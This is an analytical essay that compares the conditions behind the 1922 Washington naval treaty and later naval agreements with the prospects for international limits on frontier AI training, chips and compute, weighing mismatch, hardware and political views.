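# Conditions that enabled interwar naval agreement compared with conditions in AI development

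## What the naval treaties limited, and what an AI agreement would limit

In the interwar naval treaties, signed between 1922 and 1936, the leading sea powers limited the number, size and guns of their warships. The first was the Five-Power Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. It mainly limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest gun-armed warships of the day. Tadashi Nakatani, writing in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, calls it the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the great powers' fleets. The treaty also halted an ongoing race between rivals to build their most powerful weapon, so it bears on whether states could agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). How well the case applies to AI depends on what made the treaty possible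 and how closely AI development resembles building battleships.

### The building race, 1916 to 1921

In 1916 the United States adopted a building programme that included ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which had a battleship's heavy guns but less armor, to make them faster (The Spectator, 1921). President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world." After the country entered the war, emergency shipbuilding took priority over the big ships. The law had required every keel to be laid by 1 July 1919, but some were not, and Congress removed the deadline a week later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938). The programme continued even though German crews had by then sunk most of their own fleet at Scapa Flow.

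Japan's navy saw the programme as a threat and planned eight battleships and eight battlecruisers of its own. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* puts the Japanese naval budget at about 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921, when it was almost a third of national spending.

Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were growing obsolete. In 1920 the Admiralty proposed four battlecruisers and four battleships, at an estimated £75 million, and the Cabinet stalled for months. Contracts for the four battlecruisers went out on 24 October and 1 November 1921, less than three weeks before the Washington conference opened, and the government suspended them almost at once. The historian Matthew Wright argues in Navy General Board that the Cabinet had no serious intention of paying for these ships and wanted to bargain them away. If he is right,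 Britain's part in the three-way building race consisted largely of plans by the time the talks began.

### Hughes's offer of 12 November 1921

At the opening session, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, presented a list of ships to destroy. His proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, rested on four principles. The powers would abandon all their capital ship building programmes, scrap some older ships, base the limits on the existing strength of each navy, and measure that strength by capital ship tonnage, with smaller warships allowed in proportion. They would also build no new capital ships for at least ten years.

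The United States would scrap 15 ships it was building and 15 older ones, 845,740 tons in all. It had already spent more than $330 million on the new ones, and some were over 60 percent complete. Britain would give up its four battlecruisers and 19 older ships, or 583,375 tons. Japan would give up seven new ships and ten old ones, or 448,928 tons, and drop eight ships planned but not begun. An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times gave the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage matches the national figures, but the ships add up to 70, so the count of 66 evidently left out the four British battlecruisers.

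Hughes argued for ending naval competition outright instead of slowing it, because one building programme leads to another and any rule that let competition continue would fail to regulate it. He also said that no power could be expected to stop alone, so the sacrifices had to be joint and roughly proportional.

The treaty omitted the totals Hughes had proposed for auxiliary ships, meaning cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He had proposed 450,000 tons of surface auxiliaries each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with separate totals for submarines. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship. Navy General Board recounts that the dispute ended with Japan keeping the *Mutsu*, the United States finishing two more ships, and Britain gaining the right to build two new ones during what was supposed to be a building holiday. The final ceilings for the three powers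 were 5 percent above the 500,000 and 300,000 tons that The Spectator had reported from the opening session.

### The terms of the Five-Power Treaty

The treaty text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set one ceiling on each power's capital ships and another on its aircraft carriers. The capital ship ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, the total each power could build up to as its old ships retired. The fleets the powers kept in the meantime differed somewhat from those ceilings.

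| Power | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 525,850 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 558,950 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 | 60,000 |

The American and British figures for ships kept include the two ships each country could still complete. The French and Italian figures are in metric tons, which are about 1.6 percent lighter than the tons used for the ceilings.

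The treaty also limited individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a caliber above 16 inches. Britain could keep the 41,200-ton *Hood*, which was already afloat. To make tonnage comparable between navies, the treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship crewed, armed and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

The building holiday ran for ten years from 12 November 1921. The exceptions were Britain's two ships and some new tonnage that France and Italy could lay down from 1927. After the holiday, a power could replace a capital ship only once the ship was twenty years old, but could lay the new keel three years earlier.

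The treaty was much looser on ships smaller than capital ships. A warship of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count as a capital ship, and a navy could build as many as it liked. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), concludes that the treaty merely moved the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he therefore calls the holiday a fiction. Krepon is right that the rivalry moved to whatever the treaty left unlimited, but his conclusion seems too strong, because the powers did stop a battleship race that was under way and extended the halt in 1930.

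Several clauses guarded against evasion. Each navy had to remove the guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments from the ships it was scrapping within six months of the treaty's coming into force, and finish scrapping them within eighteen months, usually by sinking them or breaking them up. Members could not build oversized warships for countries outside the treaty or sell their own warships to foreign navies. Other articles restricted the arming of merchant ships in peacetime and froze fortifications in parts of the Pacific.

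The treaty gave no country the right to inspect another's ships or shipyards. Each power had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished construction, and had to report the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. Verification of compliance depended on these declarations and on whatever each government could learn for itself.

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923 and was to last until at least 31 December 1936. A power that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, and one departure would end the treaty for everyone. Four later dates complete the story:

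- **20 June to 4 August 1927:** the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament* documents an American, British and Japanese attempt to limit auxiliary ships, which failed.
- **22 April 1930:** the first London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday through 1936 and capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
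- **29 December 1934:** Japan gave notice that it would end the Five-Power Treaty, whose terms, as Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, pointed out, still applied until the end of 1936.
- **1936:** the second London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, joined only the United States, France and the British Empire, and kept limits on ship size and guns but set no tonnage totals.

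### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Frontier AI developers, the organizations that train models at or near the highest level of general capability, use chips, data and methods to produce these numbers rather than writing them by hand.

The chips are specialized processors that do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A developer links many thousands of them in a data center, and the processing power they supply is called compute. The data include text, computer code, images, and problems whose answers a program can check. The methods are the model's design and the procedure for adjusting its parameters.

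A training run combines the three. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The chips repeat this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing a working program, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. These stages also count as training runs because they can improve a model a great deal.

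A common rule of thumb gives the size of the first stage:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish in about 35 days. If researchers then find a method that reaches the same capability with half the operations, 50,000 chips can finish in the same time. Improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute is called algorithmic progress.

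The finished model is a computer file. Its developer can keep the file private and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Either way, running the model also takes compute, often on the same kinds of chips used to train it.

### What an AI agreement could limit

An agreement might limit compute by capping the number of advanced chips each country holds or the total capacity of its data centers. This would be the closest equivalent to the tonnage ceilings of 1922, since it limits a stock of physical equipment. It would also be the least targeted option, because a chip that can train a dangerous model can also serve a hospital or a bank.

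Training runs are a narrower target. A ceiling on the operations in any one run would work like the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship, and a multi-year ban on runs above a threshold would work like the building holiday. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would make the run in the example above illegal. After the improvement in methods, a run producing an equally capable model would need only 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and would be legal.

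The parties could instead limit capabilities directly by forbidding any model that can, for instance, break into well-defended computer networks or carry out AI research without human help. Such a rule directly restricts what is dangerous and does not go out of date when methods improve. But capabilities are hard to measure, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it during or after training, and tests can miss some capabilities.

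The delegates at Washington faced a similar choice. They cared about fighting power, which depends on armor, speed, gunnery and the age of the design. Hughes told them that, on his naval experts' advice, capital ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's strength. When the delegates argued over the *Mutsu* in December, they debated how "efficient" particular ships were and whether a design reflected the lessons of the 1916 Battle of Jutland, but the treaty still set its limits by tonnage and gun caliber. Limits on compute or training runs would also be proxies, and would work only as long as the quantity they limit tracks what models can do.

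### The conditions and how to test them

An enabling condition is a circumstance said to have made the naval agreements possible, or easier to reach. Nine are worth testing:

1. Only a few states could build a modern battle fleet.
2. Capital ships were large, slow to build and hard to hide.
3. Heavy guns, armor and big shipyards formed chokepoints, stages of production that few suppliers could perform and that rivals could not quickly replace.
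4. Battleships had no civilian market, so limits on them cost ordinary commerce little. AI, by contrast, is dual use: it serves civilian and military purposes alike.
5. The war had emptied the treasuries of the main powers.
6. The fleets belonged to governments, which could bind them by signing.
7. The shipbuilders who stood to lose orders could not block a treaty.
8. Voters were tired of war and wanted disarmament.
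9. The rivals settled their main political quarrels at the same time.

Three questions apply to each condition: whether it was present in 1921, whether it affected the outcome, and whether AI development lacks both the condition and a substitute for it. The British battlecruisers are a reason to ask the first question, since a contract is weak evidence that a government intends to build. One success cannot settle the second, because every condition present could look like a cause. The failure at Geneva helps, because a condition that held as fully in 1927 as in 1921 was not enough to produce a treaty, though it may still have been necessary. For the third question, a substitute need not resemble the original condition. The naval powers managed without inspectors, but an AI agreement could include them if data centers proved harder to watch from outside than shipyards.

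A decisive gap is a difference between the naval and AI cases that would prevent agreement by itself and that no available substitute can close. Answering yes to all three questions makes a gap a candidate but does not prove it decisive, because a condition can make agreement easier without being necessary. Losing such a condition would make an AI agreement harder to reach or narrower, but would not rule it out.

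## Three views of what the naval case shows about AI

People who write about limits on AI disagree about which of these nine conditions mattered. Proponents of the mismatch view hold that battleships suited a treaty in ways that AI never will. Proponents of the hardware view answer that advanced AI depends on scarce chips in large data centers, which governments could count much as they once counted warships. Historians of the Washington conference suggest a third, political view, that governments reach agreements when politics at home and abroad pushes them to, and that the technology only shapes the terms.

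Only the historians made the naval treaties their main subject. A few AI researchers cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent. Most of the others reason from nuclear weapons, so applying their arguments to battleships goes beyond what they wrote.

### The mismatch view: AI lacks what made ship limits workable

Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, accuse both Washington and Beijing of a category error. Both governments, they say, treat AI as a class of weapons open to "count-and-cap verification logic," when it is a general-purpose capability. On their account states compete over the inputs to AI, meaning compute, chip factories, talent and electricity.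 One model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector who counted the equipment would notice no change. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, which they then edited.)

They never mention the naval treaties, but their reasoning implies a sharp contrast with 1922. A battleship had one purpose, and no navy could turn a liner into a battleship without years of visible work, so the treaty could list ships by name and cap their total tonnage. A count of AI chips is a much less reliable guide to their use or output. A developer may use the same thousand chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a hacking tool the next, and better methods can increase what the chips produce without adding more.

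Dodge and Hochberg also make a political argument that would apply even to a weapon that was easy to count. They say that courts and regulators would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China trails in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from any rule that slows the leader. They cite the Soviet record on nuclear agreements and Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 that shared civilian nuclear technology and helped some states towards a bomb.

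Two of these cases are poor analogies for the Washington conference. The victors of 1918 imposed Versailles on a defeated country, whereas the naval powers negotiated limits that bound all of them and that any of them could end by withdrawing. Atoms for Peace spread a technology in return for promises about its use, while the 1922 treaty required its parties to scrap ships. The Soviet case is closer because it involved rivals of similar strength who bargained over their own arsenals. The dispute in that case is about how well the agreements worked.

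Dodge and Hochberg rely on the strategist Colin Gray, who published *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* in 1992, for the claim that enemies cannot restrain each other. Gray argues that states that fear each other have the most need for limits on weapons but are the least likely to agree on any that matter. States on good terms can agree easily but gain little by it, because they were unlikely to fight. In his view, politics divides rivals, and their weapons are a symptom of that division.

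The naval record counts against Gray's thesis but does not refute it. Japan's navy planned its new ships in answer to the American programme, yet Japan accepted a capital ship ceiling set at 60 percent of the American one. A defender of Gray can reply that the main naval powers were not yet true adversaries in 1921, and that the treaty broke down once Japan became one. But if every successful agreement is taken as proof that its parties were never real enemies, no evidence could count against the thesis. A fair test would judge rivalry by evidence from before the talks, such as war plans and building programmes. Judged by their building programmes, the United States and Japan were rivals when the conference opened.

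Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy is also in tension with the charge of a category error. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools that make them, and access to them over the internet. But a government can deny only what it can identify and track, and a cap would depend largely on the same ability. They might answer that an embargo needs no consent from Beijing, and that a partly evaded embargo still slows a rival while a partly evaded treaty handicaps whoever obeys it. This seems right as far as it goes, but the strong part of the mismatch view is then narrower than the slogan. Governments can count chips, but it is uncertain whether the count would track the danger and whether a rival would respect the cap.

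### An earlier list of what makes AI hard to control

The mismatch view did not begin in 2026. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, two researchers from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, had already set out the difficulties in 2023. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, gave three:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to the submarine. Many actors will have it, and a rule of "no AI" would be as vague as a nineteenth-century rule of "no industrialization."
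- AI is still emerging. Armed forces do not know what it will do for them, and many expect it to change warfare, so they want to keep their options open.
- Compliance is hard to check. A "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and a state can update its software after the inspectors have gone home.

They mainly discuss AI in weapons and armed forces rather than the training of general models, and they mention the naval agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936 only in a list of early attempts to tame industrial warfare. The list is still relevant to the charge of a category error, because those treaties restricted particular things that states made with chemistry, metallurgy and the internal combustion engine, not the technologies themselves. So a general-purpose technology does not rule out a cap, provided that negotiators can find a product or activity that is dangerous, countable and separable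 from ordinary business. The 1922 agreement capped capital ships, and the leading candidate for AI is the very large training run.

Lamberth and Scharre also describe a technique that the delegates at Washington had used, although the paper's examples are Cold War missiles. When the worrying feature of a weapon is hard to observe, states can limit something that is easy to see and slow to change, such as size, weight or payload. Several nuclear treaties restricted whole classes of missile because a rule covering only nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. The Washington limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns worked the same way.

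The naval case fits their broader theory less well. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness," meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Feasibility, in their account, then depends on clear rules, the ability to comply, the ability to verify, and the number of countries needed. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Yet the battleship was the main measure of naval power in 1921, and few people thought it crueller than other ways of sinking ships. The best explanation is that the treaty let every party keep battleships. States that would never have given up their strongest weapon agreed to own fewer battleships, in fixed proportions. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that left each side with capable models would be easier to reach than one that took them away.

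Lamberth and Scharre single out computing hardware as an especially valuable point of control for AI, because chips are physical objects and the most capable models need thousands of them. They argue that restrictions could work despite some smuggling, since a violator has to gather a great many chips before they make a difference. Dodge and Hochberg do not allow that a treaty could work despite some smuggling, although the embargo they favour depends on the same argument.

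### The hardware view: large training runs leave something to count

Proposals for agreements based on compute take up this point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and a list of precedents. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods.

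Their draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For models that already exist, it forbids further training above 10²³ operations. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspection.

The limits reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ would take nearly two years. A cheat who kept a group of chips too small to require declaration would therefore make slow progress towards a forbidden run, and one who linked many such groups would be easier to find. The ceiling is also very low by current standards. The hypothetical run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations described earlier would be 120 times larger.

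Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty twice, once as a precedent for a cap set below what states already possess and once as a precedent for declared inventories. The naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships to get under their ceilings, and they listed their ships and tonnage and promised to notify one another of replacements. Most of the other precedents are nuclear or chemical, and MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version of the draft, mentions the naval treaty only in a footnote. Scher and colleagues write that a precedent shows that governments can put a measure into effect but leaves open whether the measure will work.

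The comparison with scrapping is weak because a navy could prove it had given up a battleship by sinking it, while no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Scher and colleagues' figures show that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had published many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, so their draft limits further training instead. An AI ceiling can therefore prevent further increases but cannot return everyone to a lower level.

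Limits on hardware would also be insufficient by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run just under the ceiling would match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods. They argue that compliance would be easier to check because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The naval powers accepted no limits on research, so their engineers could study better guns, armor and engines as long as the ships stayed within the treaty's limits. The hardware view thus needs a control on research that has no precedent in the 1922 treaty, and the case for the whole scheme depends on how well that control would work.

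MIRI's draft has moved closer to the Washington model in one respect. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gave authority to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The later draft starts with only the United States and China, each holding a veto, and invites other countries to join. Hughes began similarly, proposing figures for the three largest navies and leaving France and Italy for later.

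*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a compute cap and the naval treaty. Finke considers the treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, and counts it a relative success. (The treaty lasted just under 15 years from signature to expiry, not 24 as Finke states.) The paper is mainly about how such agreements end, and the two cases differ on this point. A naval power had to give two years' notice before leaving. For a compute cap, Finke recommends four months if some country outside the agreement could catch up, because builders have finished a frontier data center in about that time and the members would need to respond. MIRI's draft specifies twelve months. Battleships took about three years to build, so a naval power that heard of a rival's departure had much more time to decide what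 to do than members of an AI agreement would have.

The best-known rival to MIRI's proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that had earlier written the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *AI 2040*, a detailed fictional account of what it recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group wants a "verified slowdown," as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it, in which several companies in several countries advance gradually. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, because American officials in the scenario believe that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. Hughes had made much the same argument about navies at the Washington conference.

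Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained how the plan would work in an 80,000 Hours (2026) interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and might add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data center. Companies would publish their research methods, and each government would regulate its own companies while the other governments checked.

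Plan A also faces a problem that the naval powers largely escaped. Their battleships aged during the building holiday, so a power that broke the agreement would have started from an aging fleet. Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing. If the deal failed after some years, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute and run faster than before. Kokotajlo proposes making the new capacity easy to destroy. Each side might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centers, or the two might build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. This would serve the same purpose as scrapping ships did in 1922, but governments would have to leave valuable property within an adversary's reach. Kokotajlo compares the deal with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the comparison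 with battleships is again an extension of his argument.

Plan A describes its proposal as technically feasible but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, so it apparently treats the main obstacle as something other than technology. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal that a state has broken a promise, but gives neither state a reason to keep the promise as leaders, technology and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the first declarations of how much compute each side owns.

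### The political view: governments decide, and technology shapes the terms

Historians of the Washington conference have long made versions of Friedman's objection. Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976) explained naval limitation chiefly through domestic politics in Washington, London and Tokyo, where leaders found that it helped them against their opponents at home. Thomas Buckley's *The United States and the Washington Conference, 1921–1922* (1970) also gave weight to pressure on the American government from Congress and the public. Their work implies that anyone drawing lessons for AI should start with domestic politics rather than with the technical feature that made battleships controllable.

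The later conferences are the strongest evidence for this reading. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to limit auxiliary ships in 1927 and succeeded in 1930. Cruisers had not become larger, slower to build or easier to count in those three years, so their physical traits cannot explain the difference. Something about the governments, their aims or their bargaining had changed.

The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution, has made the fullest political case for an AI agreement. He compares AI competition with the nuclear arms race and the Mafia's wars over the narcotics trade, but does not discuss the naval treaties. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) starts from Beijing's fear of American superiority. The United States says it wants global dominance in AI. Ferguson thinks it gained an advantage of at least six months from Mythos, a model Anthropic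 announced in spring 2026 that could find and combine flaws in the software running much of the world's computing. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack before they caught up. Their obvious countermove would be to take control of Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and that could lead to war.

Ferguson concludes that the United States and China should both want a détente, an easing of hostility, built on AI arms control. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until its missile forces had caught up in the 1970s, but he thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind. One of the United States' reasons is that its federal government has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024. The two countries could use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread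 of the bomb. AI companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson says almost nothing about how to check compliance, which is consistent with thinking that governments will find a way once they want one.

Ferguson starts from the same fact as Dodge and Hochberg, China's lag, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks China, as the weaker party, has a sincere interest in a deal, while they think it would use a deal to catch up. The Washington conference offers some support for Ferguson. Japan, with a much smaller economy than the United States, accepted an inferior ratio. In exchange, the United States, the strongest builder, abandoned most of its new battleships and gave up the most tonnage. But Japan later gave notice that it would end the treaty, so a weaker party's interest in limits may not last. For AI, China's response to inspection would help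 show which account is right. A Chinese government that wanted only delay should resist checks that would expose cheating, while one that feared an American attack should accept some of them in return for checks on the United States.

The political view has a weakness that resembles Gray's, because it is easy to infer political will from the outcome it is supposed to explain. Will can explain an outcome only if there is earlier evidence of it, such as budget votes, election campaigns, or a leader's willingness to overrule the admirals. Willing governments also need something to limit. Hughes could offer a bargain on the first day partly because he could express it in tonnage, while Ferguson's proposal has no such unit beyond the phrase "Mythos-level models."

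The hardware and political views overlap in practice. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that the will for many other policies was also missing until it suddenly appeared, and suggests that a near disaster, a popular movement or better understanding among officials could create it. In the meantime, MIRI proposes smaller steps, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two views differ mainly over trust. On the hardware view, good monitoring lets two hostile governments keep an agreement without settling their disputes. Friedman and Gray both deny this, and Gray would add that the disputes prevent the governments from reaching a worthwhile agreement at all.

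### What each view predicts about the nine conditions

The views can be tested once each has a stated position on every condition. Where a view's holders have not addressed a condition, the entry gives what their reasoning implies.

| Condition in 1921 | Mismatch view | Hardware view | Political view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable states | Dangerous AI spreads to more states and companies than any treaty can cover. | Frontier training stays with a few states, led by the United States and China, while it needs vast numbers of chips. | The number of parties affects the bargaining, but a small number does not produce a deal. |
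| Large, slow, visible ships | Equipment counts reveal little about what models can do, and caps soon go out of date. | Governments can find the large sites that matter, and can slow or offset software progress. | Willing governments accept inspectors where visibility is poor. Unwilling ones fail even when it is good. |
| Chokepoints in production | Control of supply helps one side deny chips to the other, and does not support a shared limit. | Supply stays concentrated for long enough to track new chips. | Control of supply affects who gets the better terms. |
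| No civilian market | This gap is decisive, because a cap on AI is a cap on the economy. | Limits on large training runs can leave most ordinary uses alone. | Commercial losses raise the price of a deal, and frightened leaders will pay it. |
| Empty treasuries | States that can afford to race will do so. | Fear of AI itself can replace the wish to save money. | Budget strain helps if leaders feel it before they negotiate. |
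| Fleets owned by governments | Treaties bind companies in law-abiding states and leave Chinese ones free. | Governments can bind companies through rules on data centers and chips. | A government that wants a deal can pass the laws to carry it out. |
| Shipbuilders unable to block a treaty | Rivalry between states would prevent a deal even if companies stayed silent. | Industry can delay a deal but cannot make it unworkable. | Lobbying can defeat a deal, so the strength of AI companies matters a great deal. |
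| War-weary voters | Public concern restrains democracies and helps their rivals. | A crisis could create enough public demand quickly. | Agreement follows shifts in public and legislative opinion. |
| Political quarrels settled | No meaningful limit will last between real adversaries. | Monitoring and easily destroyed data centers can stand in for trust. | Leaders can ease the rivalry and limit AI in the same negotiation. |

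## Five naval powers and the many developers of AI

The first of the nine conditions is that few states could build a modern battle fleet. In 1921 only the United States, Britain and Japan counted as major naval powers, according to 1914-1918-online. France and Italy had stopped work on the battleships begun around 1914. The three major powers could therefore halt the building race on their own, and they needed France and Italy to sign for a different reason.

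### Who had to sign in 1922

Britain did not want to be the only European country under a naval limit, so Hughes needed France and Italy as well. The French delegates asked for ten new ships of 35,000 tons each, which would have given France twice the tonnage it finally accepted. Hughes bypassed them and appealed to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, who gave way on capital ships but refused a similar ratio for cruisers and submarines. Italy wanted equality with France and got it. Both countries gave up little by accepting a lower limit, since neither was building battleships.

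The number of parties in 1922 was small largely because of the First World War, not because of a lasting feature of naval technology. Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary had all been building modern battleships in 1914, so a treaty that year would have needed eight parties instead of five. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles left Germany six old battleships, limited any replacement to 10,000 tons and forbade submarines. Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and revolution and civil war had taken Russia out of naval competition. The United States did not invite Russia's Soviet government to the Washington conference.

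A few smaller navies also owned modern battleships. Argentina, Brazil and Chile had bought theirs from American and British yards. The treaty ended such purchases by banning its members from building warships above its size limits for other countries.

### What the outsiders did next

Attempts to extend the Washington rules to other countries achieved little. In February 1924 the League of Nations brought naval experts to Rome for this purpose, but they reached no agreement. The Soviet delegate asked for about 490,000 tons of capital ships, close to the American ceiling, although the Soviet navy had a handful of old battleships.

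Three years later, the United States proposed negotiations among a smaller group. In *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations*, Coolidge (1927) announced on 10 February that he was inviting the other four signatories to limit auxiliary ships. According to the newspaper report *COOLIDGE INVITATION*, France objected that the League now had the duty of arranging a general limitation and that a conference of only certain powers might prejudice that work. Another report, *WORLD'S NAVIES*, adds that small powers sat on the League's disarmament commission alongside the great ones. By April, France would not send even an observer and was insisting that naval, land and air forces were inseparable, according to the Gisborne Times' *FRANCE DOGMATIC* (1927).

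Italy stayed away too. *ALTERNATIVE PLAN* reported from Washington that American officials had not expected Italy to accept limits while France refused them, and they fell back on seeking a treaty with Britain and Japan alone. The three powers met at Geneva but failed to agree, so having fewer parties did not guarantee success.

When the same three powers reached agreement in London in 1930, France and Italy signed parts of the treaty but not its tonnage limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain worried about what those two might build, so the negotiators added an "escalator clause" in Article 21. If a country outside those limits built ships that threatened the security of one of the three, that power could exceed its own limit after telling the other two, which could then increase theirs in proportion.

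Germany had a weak navy and was not invited to the Washington conference, but it later helped to restart battleship building in Europe. In 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, a ship with 11-inch guns and an official displacement of 10,000 tons, the Versailles maximum. The ship could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships. France responded with the battleship *Dunkerque* in 1932, and Italy responded to France with two 35,000-ton battleships in 1934. Neither France nor Italy broke its treaty commitments, because the 1930 treaty, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let both build the replacement tonnage they had been entitled to begin in 1927 and 1929.

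In March 1935 Adolf Hitler renounced the Versailles limits on German arms. Britain then made its own terms with Germany, without the consent of France or Italy. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, it accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, with a higher allowance for submarines. Britain argued that a limited German fleet was better than an unlimited one, which may have been true in 1935. But the agreement also gave Germany, which had stayed outside the 1922 limits, a larger share than France, which had joined at the start. Thirty-five percent of the British capital ship ceiling of 525,000 tons was 183,750 tons, and France had accepted 175,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

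Britain made further agreements with Germany, the Soviet Union, Poland and the Nordic countries in 1937 and 1938 to extend the second London treaty's limits on ship size to them. War began before the agreements could restrain much shipbuilding.

### How many parties an agreement needs

A common argument against large agreements is that the number of pairs of members grows faster than the number of members. A group of *n* parties forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parties form 10 pairs and 12 form 66. Any pair may quarrel over ratios, inspections or past grievances. The formula is only a rough guide, because many pairs have little to argue about. Italy and Japan had few naval disputes in 1921, while disputes between France and Italy held up two conferences.

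A more useful number is the fewest members an agreement needs so that no outsider can undermine it. An outsider can undermine a limit if it can exceed that limit before the members can notice and respond.

Suppose twelve states have some ability to build a dangerous technology. The two leaders agree on a limit and would need twelve months to respond to a breach. State A could exceed the limit in six months, state B in twenty-four, and the other eight in five years or more. A would have to join the agreement, but the other nine would not. The agreement would then have three parties and three pairs of states to reconcile, instead of 66 pairs among all twelve. If better methods later cut B's time to nine months, B would also have to join.

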